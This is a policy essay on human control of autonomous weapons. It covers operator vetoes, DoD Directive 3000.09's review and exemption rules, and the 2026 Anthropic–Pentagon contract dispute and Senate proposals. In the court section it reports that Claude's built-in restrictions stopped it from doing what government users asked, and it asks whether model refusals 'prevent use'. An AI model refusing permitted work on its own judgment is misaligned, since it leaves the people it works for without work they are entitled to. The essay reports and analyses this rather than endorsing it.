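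The argument for a veto is that people understand context better than machines do and will notice some of the machines' mistakes. Unlike dignity, this is a direct reason for a veto, because the operator needs to act only when something looks wrong. The argument fails if the operator, like a Patriot crew, sees only what the machine sees. Even Ramos, who had three separate sources of information, had no warning because all three agreed.

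Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that machines could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, Arkin reasons, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors quickly. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment," people's tendency under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin writes that this tendency probably contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

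Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office, in which about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by hitting them or needlessly destroying their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. The survey shows that people often fall short, but it isn't evidence of how well a machine would do, and Arkin himself thought it too early to know whether his project would succeed.

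Even if Arkin is right about machines, he compares them with soldiers under fire, whereas an operator with a veto is often far from the fighting and doesn't need to shoot in self-defense. Arkin also worries about "numbed killing" by remote control, but his robot isn't meant to solve that problem. According to *Robots and respect*, he has suggested that an operator could monitor a robot's ethical reasoning and step in when necessary. So his argument could justify replacing soldiers with robots while keeping the operator's veto.

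Philosophers also disagree about whether fewer mistakes would be enough. *Robots and respect* argues that the standard for sparing civilians may be perfection. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse this by saying that other soldiers kill three. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the opposite worry, that insisting on human control might preserve "moral purity while permitting greater actual harm."

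### What ten prevented mistakes cost

Some invented numbers help show when a veto reduces harm. Suppose an autonomous weapon attempts 1,000 engagements and 20 are wrong, perhaps because the target is a civilian truck. The operator stops half of those 20, but also stops 1% of the 980 right ones out of doubt or confusion. The veto then prevents ten wrong engagements and about ten right ones.

Leaving aside staffing and delay, the veto is worth having in this example if carrying out a wrong strike is at least as bad as blocking a sound one. The table shows what happens when one of the invented numbers changes.

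| Invented case, per 1,000 engagements | Mistakes prevented | Sound engagements lost | Sound engagements lost per mistake prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong; operator stops half of them and 1% of the right ones | 10 | about 10 | about 1 |
| Confusing battlefield: 100 wrong, same operator | 50 | 9 | about 0.2 |
| Nervous operator: 20 wrong, but stops 5% of the right ones | 10 | 49 | about 5 |
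| Better machine: 2 wrong, same operator as in the first row | 1 | about 10 | about 10 |

The last row is a problem for supporters of a veto. The operator performs as well as before, but about ten of the eleven stops are now mistakes because the machine makes so few errors. If machines improve as Arkin hopes, a veto will become harder to justify by its results, unless operators improve too or wrong strikes are far worse than lost ones. Experiments are needed to measure how well real operators perform, and the results could change any of these figures.

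Requiring consent can stop many more sound engagements than a veto does. Suppose that in the first case the operator has time to judge only 600 of the 1,000 engagements, with the same proportion of wrong ones. Under a veto, the other 400 go ahead, and the operator prevents about six mistakes and loses about six sound engagements. If the weapon needs consent, those 400 do not happen, which prevents another eight mistakes but loses another 392 sound engagements, or 49 for each mistake. A commander who cares only about results would therefore require this operator's consent only if a wrong strike were more than 49 times as bad as a lost sound one.

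That threshold may not be as high as it sounds. A wrong strike might kill a family, while a lost engagement might only delay an attack on an empty supply truck by ten minutes. But anyone who accepts the standard of perfection will reject this calculation, because it trades civilian lives against military gains. They would have little reason to be satisfied with the veto either, since ten of the original 20 wrong strikes still go ahead.

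### Pauses, jamming and speed

An operator also slows a weapon down, which could be useful in a crisis. Asaro warns that weapons that can open fire by themselves could start or widen a conflict that political leaders wanted to avoid. He compares this with the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading accelerated a 1,000-point fall in the Dow Jones stock index. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* lists escalation as a strategic concern and failures that cascade at machine speed as a military one.

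The danger is plausible, but a stock market is only an analogy, and a veto may not be the right protection. Suppose two navies' armed drones patrol the same strait, and one misreads a maneuver and fires. An operator on the other side has a few seconds to veto the return fire. The screen correctly identifies the target as an enemy vessel that has just attacked, so the operator sees no mistake to stop. An officer who knew about the wider crisis might want to deactivate every drone in the strait. Requiring consent for the first shot might also have prevented the exchange. A veto over single strikes helps only if the person who holds it knows the political stakes and has time to use it.

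Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons, but his *Killer Robots* sets out the military arguments against waiting for an operator. An enemy would probably attack the communications network early, because success could disable every robot that depends on it. Combat is also getting faster, especially in the air, and may become too fast for a person to make the decisions. Weapons that wait for an operator would then lose to weapons that do not. Once one country had weapons that do not wait, every other country would have a strong incentive to get them.

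Jamming is a good reason not to require a veto over every strike, because a weapon under that rule could not attack when the link failed. But it doesn't justify leaving out the veto when the link works. The fear of losing is likely to influence what countries do, but it doesn't show that they should do it. *Robots and respect* draws the opposite lesson from this competition, concluding that a global treaty may be the only way to prevent the weapons' development.

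Speed matters most when the target can shoot back within seconds, as an enemy fighter jet may be able to do to another jet but a parked truck usually can't do to a drone. Asking for approval could still cause long delays if one operator oversaw fifty drones, though the commander could then add operators or send fewer drones.

### Incoming missiles and people on the ground

These arguments give different answers for a ship under missile attack and for soldiers in a village. On the ship, failing to fire at a real missile could kill the crew, and there may be no second chance to intercept it. Firing by mistake often only wastes ammunition on a decoy, but it can be far worse, as when Patriot batteries shot down allied jets in 2003. Nobody is aboard the missile, so the dignity argument applies only to people hit by mistake. Requiring the operator's consent for each strike would be hard to defend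 when the operator cannot keep up. It would be easier to defend having a commander decide when to switch on the automatic mode and letting the operator veto strikes when there is time.

Critics of autonomous weapons accept some of this. Ramos thinks such weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to mistake for a target. Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons without meaningful human control, but would regulate the rest. For the regulated weapons, it lists the operator's ability to intervene as one possible component of control, along with limits on the area, duration and types of target. Horowitz cites the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has recently used against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea, as proof that people can exercise judgment by choosing when to turn on an automatic mode. He says the Navy has used it safely for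 decades, but doesn't mention that Phalanx rounds hit the USS Missouri in 1991.

In the village, a wrong strike may kill a child or a soldier who is trying to surrender. A lost engagement is often less serious, because the attackers may get another chance. Telling who is a fighter depends on the kind of context Ramos describes, and the dignity argument applies in full. All this favors requiring consent from an operator who has enough time and information to refuse. The balance could shift if enemy soldiers were about to overrun an outpost, because each lost engagement might then lead to a defender's death. That would give the outpost's commander a reason to accept a veto instead of consent, but it would not answer the dignity objection.

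Tanks, warships and bombers are a harder case because they are easier than people for software to recognize, but they have crews. *Robots and respect* accepts that machines may outperform humans at identifying such targets within a limited area. A ban on weapons that target people would prevent a machine from selecting an infantryman, but it might not protect the crew of the tank beside him.

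## What does the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems require?

US policy requires every weapon to allow "appropriate" human judgment, but it does not require that an operator approve a strike or be able to veto it. Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before it is developed and again before it is fielded, unless the weapon is exempt. A veto matters mainly because it helps some defensive weapons qualify for an exemption.

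### The text in force

The current version of the directive appears to be the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023, and replaced a directive from November 2012. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update. As of December 2, 2026, there was no reliable public report that it had done so. The department could have issued a new text without announcing it, but it made both earlier versions public.

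The memorandum doesn't specify what should change. It tells the department to follow a policy of faster AI adoption that includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," which could mean lighter reviews. It also calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." A veto would meet that definition, but withdrawing a faulty drone after it had hit the wrong target might meet it too. In a letter about the planned update, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the update would keep autonomous weapons from attacking American troops by mistake, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risk.

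The memorandum also orders an annual review, which CSIS calls the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The previous revision came after ten years, so the rules could now change much more often.

### Rules for every weapon

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example through a wire. That last exclusion would probably apply to an American version of the fiber-optic drones in Ukraine, because a person steers them until impact. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the directive would treat AI agents that analyze incoming data and propose attack plans to commanders.

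The directive's main rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The glossary does not define "appropriate." A commander's decision to launch may be enough to satisfy the rule, because it covers commanders as well as operators and refers to force in general. A separate clause requires the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapons to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

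The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing."

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a ten-kilometer square for missile launchers for one hour. After 55 minutes the drone finds a launcher driving toward the edge of the square. If the drone can't strike it inside the square and within the hour, it must break off or ask the operator. A drone without a radio link can only break off, so the limits on area and time still apply when jamming prevents a remote operator from vetoing a strike.

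However, the rule does little about errors inside the limits. If the drone mistakes a school bus in the middle of the square for a launcher, the rule does not require it to stop or ask the operator. The directive also sets no maximum area or duration, so a commander could intend an all-day search of an entire province.

The controls must show trained operators which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform by itself. They must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions." The directive doesn't specify how quickly deactivation must work or whether it must still be possible after launch. A switch on the launcher of a Harpy-type drone might therefore meet this requirement, although it could not stop a drone already in the air.

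The longest technical requirements concern testing. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it, and look for unexpected behavior. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it. Changes after the initial operational tests require further testing, especially if they create a new operating state or alter the "state transition matrix," which describes how the weapon can move between states. Testers could then have to repeat operational tests on the whole system. These rules should catch a software update that lets a drone attack by default when it previously needed an operator's consent, provided that someone reports the update as a change.

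The directive sets no pass mark for these tests. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, and designers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The definition adds that reducing them does not mean "never engaging targets." If a weapon made 20 mistakes in 1,000 engagements, a tester could not decide from the directive alone whether to reject it. The directive assigns oversight of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the department's research and engineering office.

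### No clause requires a human in the loop

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which appeared before the 2023 revision, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never occurs in the department's policy. The revised directive does not use it either, though many people believe that US policy requires a human in the loop.

The best textual argument that the directive requires a veto comes from the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats. One principle commits the department to building AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior." A drone diving at a school bus is surely showing unintended behavior, so one could argue that somebody must be able to stop it.

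But the principle doesn't explicitly require a person to do the stopping, so an automatic cutoff might count. It also doesn't require the stop to come soon enough to save a particular target. Grounding every drone of that model the next morning would count as deactivating deployed systems. The principle also applies only to AI, which might not include older software that matches radar signals against a list.

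The directive's structure is a stronger reason to doubt this reading. Its definition of autonomous weapons explicitly covers more than those that operators can override, and officials can approve the others through a review. Reviewing unsupervised weapons would make little sense if another clause already ruled them out. The veto appears by name only in the definition of operator-supervised weapons, a category that matters because of the exemptions.

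### Senior review

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs three approvals again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. At each stage, any one of the three can block the weapon by withholding approval.

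At the development stage, the officials verify that the weapon's design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. By the fielding stage, they require demonstrations and test results, a completed legal review, and a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

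Formal development begins fairly late, after engineers have completed a preliminary design review, so a company can do a good deal of early work on an autonomous weapon before it needs approval. Fielding means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A military unit that uses a prototype in combat is fielding it, even if the unit calls this an experiment.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change "substantially." Retraining an anti-radar drone to attack trucks as well would clearly require a review, while a small improvement to its radar recognition probably would not. For cases in between, a working group of officials from across the department can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a military service or agency asks.

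Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that protect occupied bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks.
- Operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

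The last three exemptions apply only to weapons used against "materiel" (equipment). These weapons may not select people as targets but presumably may select crewed aircraft, so an air-defense battery could qualify even though it might shoot down a friendly jet. Exempt weapons must still meet the general rules, pass a legal review and go through the ordinary process for buying weapons. Officials should document the reason for the exemption before development and again before fielding.

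The exemptions may determine what a supervised weapon must do when an enemy jams its link. By definition, its operators must be able to end an engagement "including in the event of a weapon system failure," and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Under these definitions, a weapon that keeps attacking after jamming has removed the veto probably does not count as operator-supervised. Its designers would have to make it hold fire, give the operator another way to stop it, or submit it for senior review. This reading is plausible, but the department has not publicly confirmed it.

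In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The waiver does not cover the main rule on human judgment or the rules on testing. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

There is little public evidence of how strict the review is in practice. CSIS calls it "incredibly rigorous," which fairly describes the written requirements. But Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through it, and that an official refused to discuss individual weapons at a briefing in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department gave the same answer that September. DefenseScoop's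 *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026.

The lack of known approvals could mean that officials have rejected weapons, that developers avoid projects that would need review, or that the approvals are secret. According to Just Security, the directive means that the military does not currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and no known reports contradict this. More exactly, the directive authorizes none in advance and leaves each one to the reviewers. Just Security also mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as a project that could eventually reach full autonomy.

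### A ship's gun, an anti-radar drone and a drone that hunts soldiers

The table shows how these rules would apply to three weapons if the department were buying them new and each version had only the mode described.

| Weapon | Operator's power | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles | Veto | Operator-supervised | No |
| Ship's gun against missiles | None after activation | Autonomous, unsupervised | Yes |
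| Anti-radar drone | None after launch | Autonomous, unsupervised | Yes |
| Anti-radar drone | Veto | Operator-supervised | Yes |
| Anti-radar drone | Chooses the radar | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that hunts soldiers | Veto | Operator-supervised | Yes |
| Drone that hunts soldiers | Consent to each target | Semi-autonomous | No |

A gun like the Phalanx fits the exemption for defending crewed ships almost perfectly, because it fires at missiles in sudden attacks and sailors can hold its fire. Without the hold-fire control, the gun would need signatures from three senior officials before development and three more before fielding. The veto therefore spares the gun this review, even though a burst can end before a sailor has time to react. The directive sets no minimum time for a sailor to intervene. One could argue that the gun is operator-supervised only if the sailor can stop it "before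 unacceptable levels of damage occur," but the exemption means that the senior officials never have to consider the question.

An anti-radar drone like the Harpy selects its own target after launch, and nobody can call it off. It is also an offensive weapon, so it needs senior review. Giving the operator a veto would make it an operator-supervised weapon but would not exempt it from this review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense. The reviewers might well value the veto, but they could also approve the drone without one if they were satisfied with the limits on its search.

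The drone could also avoid review if an operator picked a particular radar from sensor data, because it would then be semi-autonomous. It could still lock onto the radar after launch, as long as the crew's procedures maximized the chance that its seeker would find only that radar when the seeker switched on. Replacing the warhead with a jammer would probably exempt the drone as well.

A less obvious way is to use the supervised version to protect uncrewed aircraft. Unlike the exemption for defending crewed ships and bases, the one for defending uncrewed vehicles isn't limited to local defense or to sudden and massed attacks. A lawyer could argue that destroying radars along the route of an uncrewed bomber defends the bomber. That reading seems to stretch the word "defending," but the text doesn't clearly rule it out.

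The drone that hunts soldiers needs review whether or not an operator has a veto, because its targets are people. The directive doesn't prohibit it, and three officials could approve it if they were satisfied that its design and planned use allowed enough human judgment, complied with the law of war and accounted for the risk to civilians. They could hardly approve it with the instruction that Kokhanovskyy described near Bakhmut, to kill everything it sees, because that instruction doesn't spare anyone who is not a target.

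If an operator approves each soldier as a target, the same airframe counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The definition does not specify how long the operator must have to decide or how clear the image must be. The general rules require controls that support "informed and appropriate decisions," so a system that gives the operator a blurred picture and two seconds to decide should fail in testing, but the senior officials would not be the ones checking this.

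A commander may not change the drone's mode later without approval. The directive requires the heads of combatant commands, who direct US forces in each region, to use weapons consistently with their approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. They need specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside an exemption. Ordering a consent-only drone to attack unless its operator objects would break this rule without that approval, even if the drone's software already allowed it. It is less clear whether a drone like the Altius, which can reportedly attack by itself but waits for its operator's approval, has an autonomous mode in which it is "intended" to function. If so, it needs review from the start.

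### What changed in 2023

Breaking Defense reported at the time that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and the working group, but imposed no major new limits. It also quoted Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, telling reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change." The overall approach did not change much, but several smaller changes affect what operators can do or who carries out checks.

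| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Supervised defense exempt from review | Crewed bases and platforms | Also uncrewed vehicles, and networked weapons located elsewhere |
| Senior military reviewer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
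| Waiver in urgent cases | Cannot cover the legal review | No stated exception for the legal review |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link | Must not choose new targets | No separate rule |

The most serious change in the Department of Defense's 2023 directive seems to be that it omits a rule about lost communications. Under the 2012 version, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could attack only targets that an authorized person had already selected.

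The practical effect is probably smaller than it looks. Under the 2012 directive, a drone that broke the rule lost its exemption and needed senior review. Under the 2023 version, a drone intended to choose new targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review too. The versions differ most clearly on drones that choose new targets by accident when jammed. The old rule specified exactly what the design had to prevent, whereas the new text requires engineers to minimize the probability and consequences of many possible failures, including this one.

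The change to waivers may also matter less than the table suggests. The 2023 waiver covers only the senior review and its requirements, not the separate section that requires the military services to conduct a legal review of every weapon. A lawyer would therefore still have to examine the drone, though perhaps not as part of the senior officials' decision.

The new exemption for uncrewed vehicles more clearly loosens the directive. The usual argument for letting a ship's gun fire without waiting for approval is that the delay could kill the crew. An uncrewed boat has no crew to protect, so the argument for skipping senior review rests on the value of the boat and its mission. The boat's supervisor is also likely to be far away and dependent on a radio link, which makes their veto less reliable than that of a sailor beside the controls.

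Other changes make the directive stricter. Reviewers must now consider risks to people and objects that are not targets, and the definition of a specific target group makes it harder to present a search for any tank as an attack on a chosen formation. The new text also replaces "human operator" with "operator" and "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised," which has little effect because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

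### The dispute over "appropriate"

The US government defends the vagueness of "appropriate" as deliberate. In a 2016 statement that Just Security describes, American diplomats at the United Nations said that the right level of human judgment changes with the weapon's environment. It may also depend on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways it could fail. One fixed rule would not suit both a ship under missile attack and soldiers in a village, which supports this view.

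Human Rights Watch wants international law to require meaningful human control, which the directive does not require. In its analysis of the 2023 text, the group argues that the directive does nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons. It also calls for more openness about the department's weapon reviews and asks who decides whether a weapon needs one. Outsiders can't see how officials apply the word "appropriate." If the department published even a short account of a weapon it had rejected, readers would learn something about where the limit lies.

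"Meaningful" is not much more precise, and Just Security calls the two terms equally ambiguous. But they may set different minimums for human involvement. "Appropriate" judgment can mean no human involvement after launch if the circumstances justify it. "Meaningful" control suggests that some weapons leave people with too little control whatever the circumstances, although its supporters disagree about where the limit is.

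The two standards could lead to the same result for many weapons. An anti-radar drone that searches a small area of empty sea for 20 minutes might pass both. They differ most over the drone that hunts soldiers, which Human Rights Watch would ban but three officials could approve under the directive without announcing their decision.

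## How far can Congress and AI suppliers bind the Pentagon on human control?

Congress could require human control by law, but so far it has mostly required the Pentagon to report on its autonomous weapons. An AI company can refuse to let the military use its product in such weapons, but the military can then buy from a competitor.

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own rule. The secretary of defense can rewrite it, the deputy secretary can waive senior review in urgent cases, and the president can order a new version, as President Trump did in June 2026. A rule that the Pentagon cannot change by itself has to be set elsewhere, such as in a statute or a contract.

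### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, relied on a contract. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude to support military operations since 2024, according to an April 2026 order from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. According to the court's later account, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans."

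In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

In a public statement that day, Amodei called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove necessary. He objected, however, that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human in the loop. Better models could in time meet this objection, since it concerns errors rather than human dignity. The refusal plainly covered a drone that nobody can call off, but it is less clear whether "lethal autonomous warfare" also covered a drone whose operator has a veto, because the phrase is not one of the directive's categories.

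The Pentagon replied that the government decides how to use its weapons within the law. A spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. But the department would not let a supplier write that limit into a contract. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later argued that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The disagreement mattered in practice because US law does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" includes them.

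On February 27 Hegseth publicly ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company whose products might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He made the formal determination on March 3. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

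### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had acted under two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again in August. According to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026), she found that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation." Her final order blocks the measures Anthropic challenged there but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

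The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute, a 2018 law on supply-chain security. It refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation then under way. The majority concluded that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks."

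Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

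Both courts were deciding what the government may do to a company that won't sell on its terms, not whether a machine may select and attack people or whether an operator must be able to stop it. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would keep Claude out of certain weapons without putting an operator in charge of them. The result could still affect other suppliers. Fewer companies will insist on limits if doing so can lose them their business with other military contractors as well as their Pentagon contracts.

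Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a friend-of-the-court brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed one. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) says it filed the only such brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations."

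That veto is quite different from an operator's because a company sets its terms months before a strike and knows nothing about the particular target, whereas an operator may see a school bus beside it. Thayer has a good point that voters can't remove a company's executives, and that an army needs to know its software will work. This argument is stronger against software that might refuse an order mid-operation than against a contract term the department can read before signing. It also does little to answer Amodei's claim about reliability, which the people who built the model probably understand better than most of their customers do.

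### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department as Anthropic's deadline expired. The wording OpenAI published in late February allows the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

The second half of that sentence narrows the first considerably. The directive requires appropriate human judgment, which can mean a commander's decision to launch. If three senior officials approved a drone that searches for enemy trucks with no link to an operator, Department policy would not require anyone to control the drone's choice of truck. The contract therefore would not seem to prohibit OpenAI's models from making that choice.

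The agreement may add two other limits. OpenAI said that the agreement refers to the policies in force at signing, so loosening the directive later would not change the contract. It also said that the department would use its models only through the cloud and not on the weapons themselves. That rules out the kind of weapon that investigators described in Zaporizhzhia, because a drone that has lost its link cannot reach a distant data center. But a model in a data center could still pick targets and send them to drones that have a working link, and neither limit gives an operator a veto.

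### Who may switch the software off

NSPM-11, the June memorandum that ordered an update of the directive, also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves unclear whether a company could also disable a system with approval. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), indicates that it could.

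The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers. Breaking Defense sees Anthropic as the obvious target, but notes that an exception could allow the National Security Agency to keep using the company's Claude Mythos model.

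These clauses restrict a company's power to deactivate its own product. They do not weaken an operator's veto, because a soldier who aborts a strike acts for the government. Suppose a supplier discovers that its latest update makes targeting software mistake ambulances for army trucks. It can warn the Pentagon, but it cannot switch the software off until an official agrees, and a strike could go wrong in the meantime. But a supplier that could switch the software off alone might do so while a base was relying on it for defense, and so might a hacker who broke into the supplier's network.

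The White House defends the change as a way to keep troops from depending on a single vendor. Critics worry more about haste. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

NSPM-11 doesn't mention refusals by AI models, although the D.C. Circuit's opinion shows that they were part of the dispute with Anthropic. It is therefore unclear whether a model that declines certain requests because of its training "prevents use" of itself. If it does, suppliers would have to remove those refusals from military versions or get the government to accept them. The rule may also not last, because a later president could replace NSPM-11, just as it replaced a memorandum by President Biden.

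### What Congress already makes the Pentagon report

Congress has made it harder for the Pentagon to change its policy unnoticed. Section 251 of the 2024 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets military policy, requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of a change to the directive. Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires regular reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the 2026 act covers notification of waivers. The 2026 act also created a committee of senior officials to write policy on advanced AI and called for a standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

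None of these laws requires that an operator have any particular power over a weapon. But if the department has quietly updated the directive, or officials have approved an autonomous weapon, the defense committees should know about it even if the public does not. The committees can then question officials or cut a program's funding, but the department does not have to wait for their permission.

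Congress also has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which published a study of the Pentagon's AI projects in October 2026. According to NPR's coverage of the study, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), officials told the auditors that AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The projects included weapons work on recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage.

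Target recognition software matters for a veto because it may determine what an operator sees before deciding whether to stop a strike. The guidelines apply to AI generally, so the finding doesn't show that any weapon skipped senior review. It does weaken the assumption that programs will follow a rule just because the department has written it down, which is one reason to put the rule in a statute. Someone would still have to check that programs comply with the statute.

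### The Senate committee's rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed such a statute in June 2026, in its draft of the 2027 defense authorization act. The committee approved the draft 18 to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The rules on autonomous weapons came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

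The draft would turn the directive's main standard into law by essentially banning the use of autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026). Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, with adding a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

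Repeating "appropriate" in a statute would not make it more precise, but the draft goes on to list what it requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to:

- let human operators supervise them;
- include methods for intervention or termination;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
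- keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets.

The draft comes closer to requiring an operator's veto than the directive does, though it does not require the operator's consent to each strike. The directive requires a way to end engagements only for weapons that count as operator-supervised. If every autonomous weapon needed a method of intervention, a drone like the Harpy, which nobody can call off after launch, would seem to be illegal.

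A Pentagon lawyer could read the list more loosely. "Termination" might mean a timer that makes the drone destroy itself after an hour, or a switch that a soldier can use only before launch. The requirement sets no deadline by which an order to stop must take effect, so a ship's gun could comply even if its burst ended before a sailor could react. A drone could also have a working abort function that an enemy then jams. The draft would write into law the existing senior review, which is partly meant to consider weapons that operators cannot override. This makes it harder to argue that the committee meant to outlaw all such weapons. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology.

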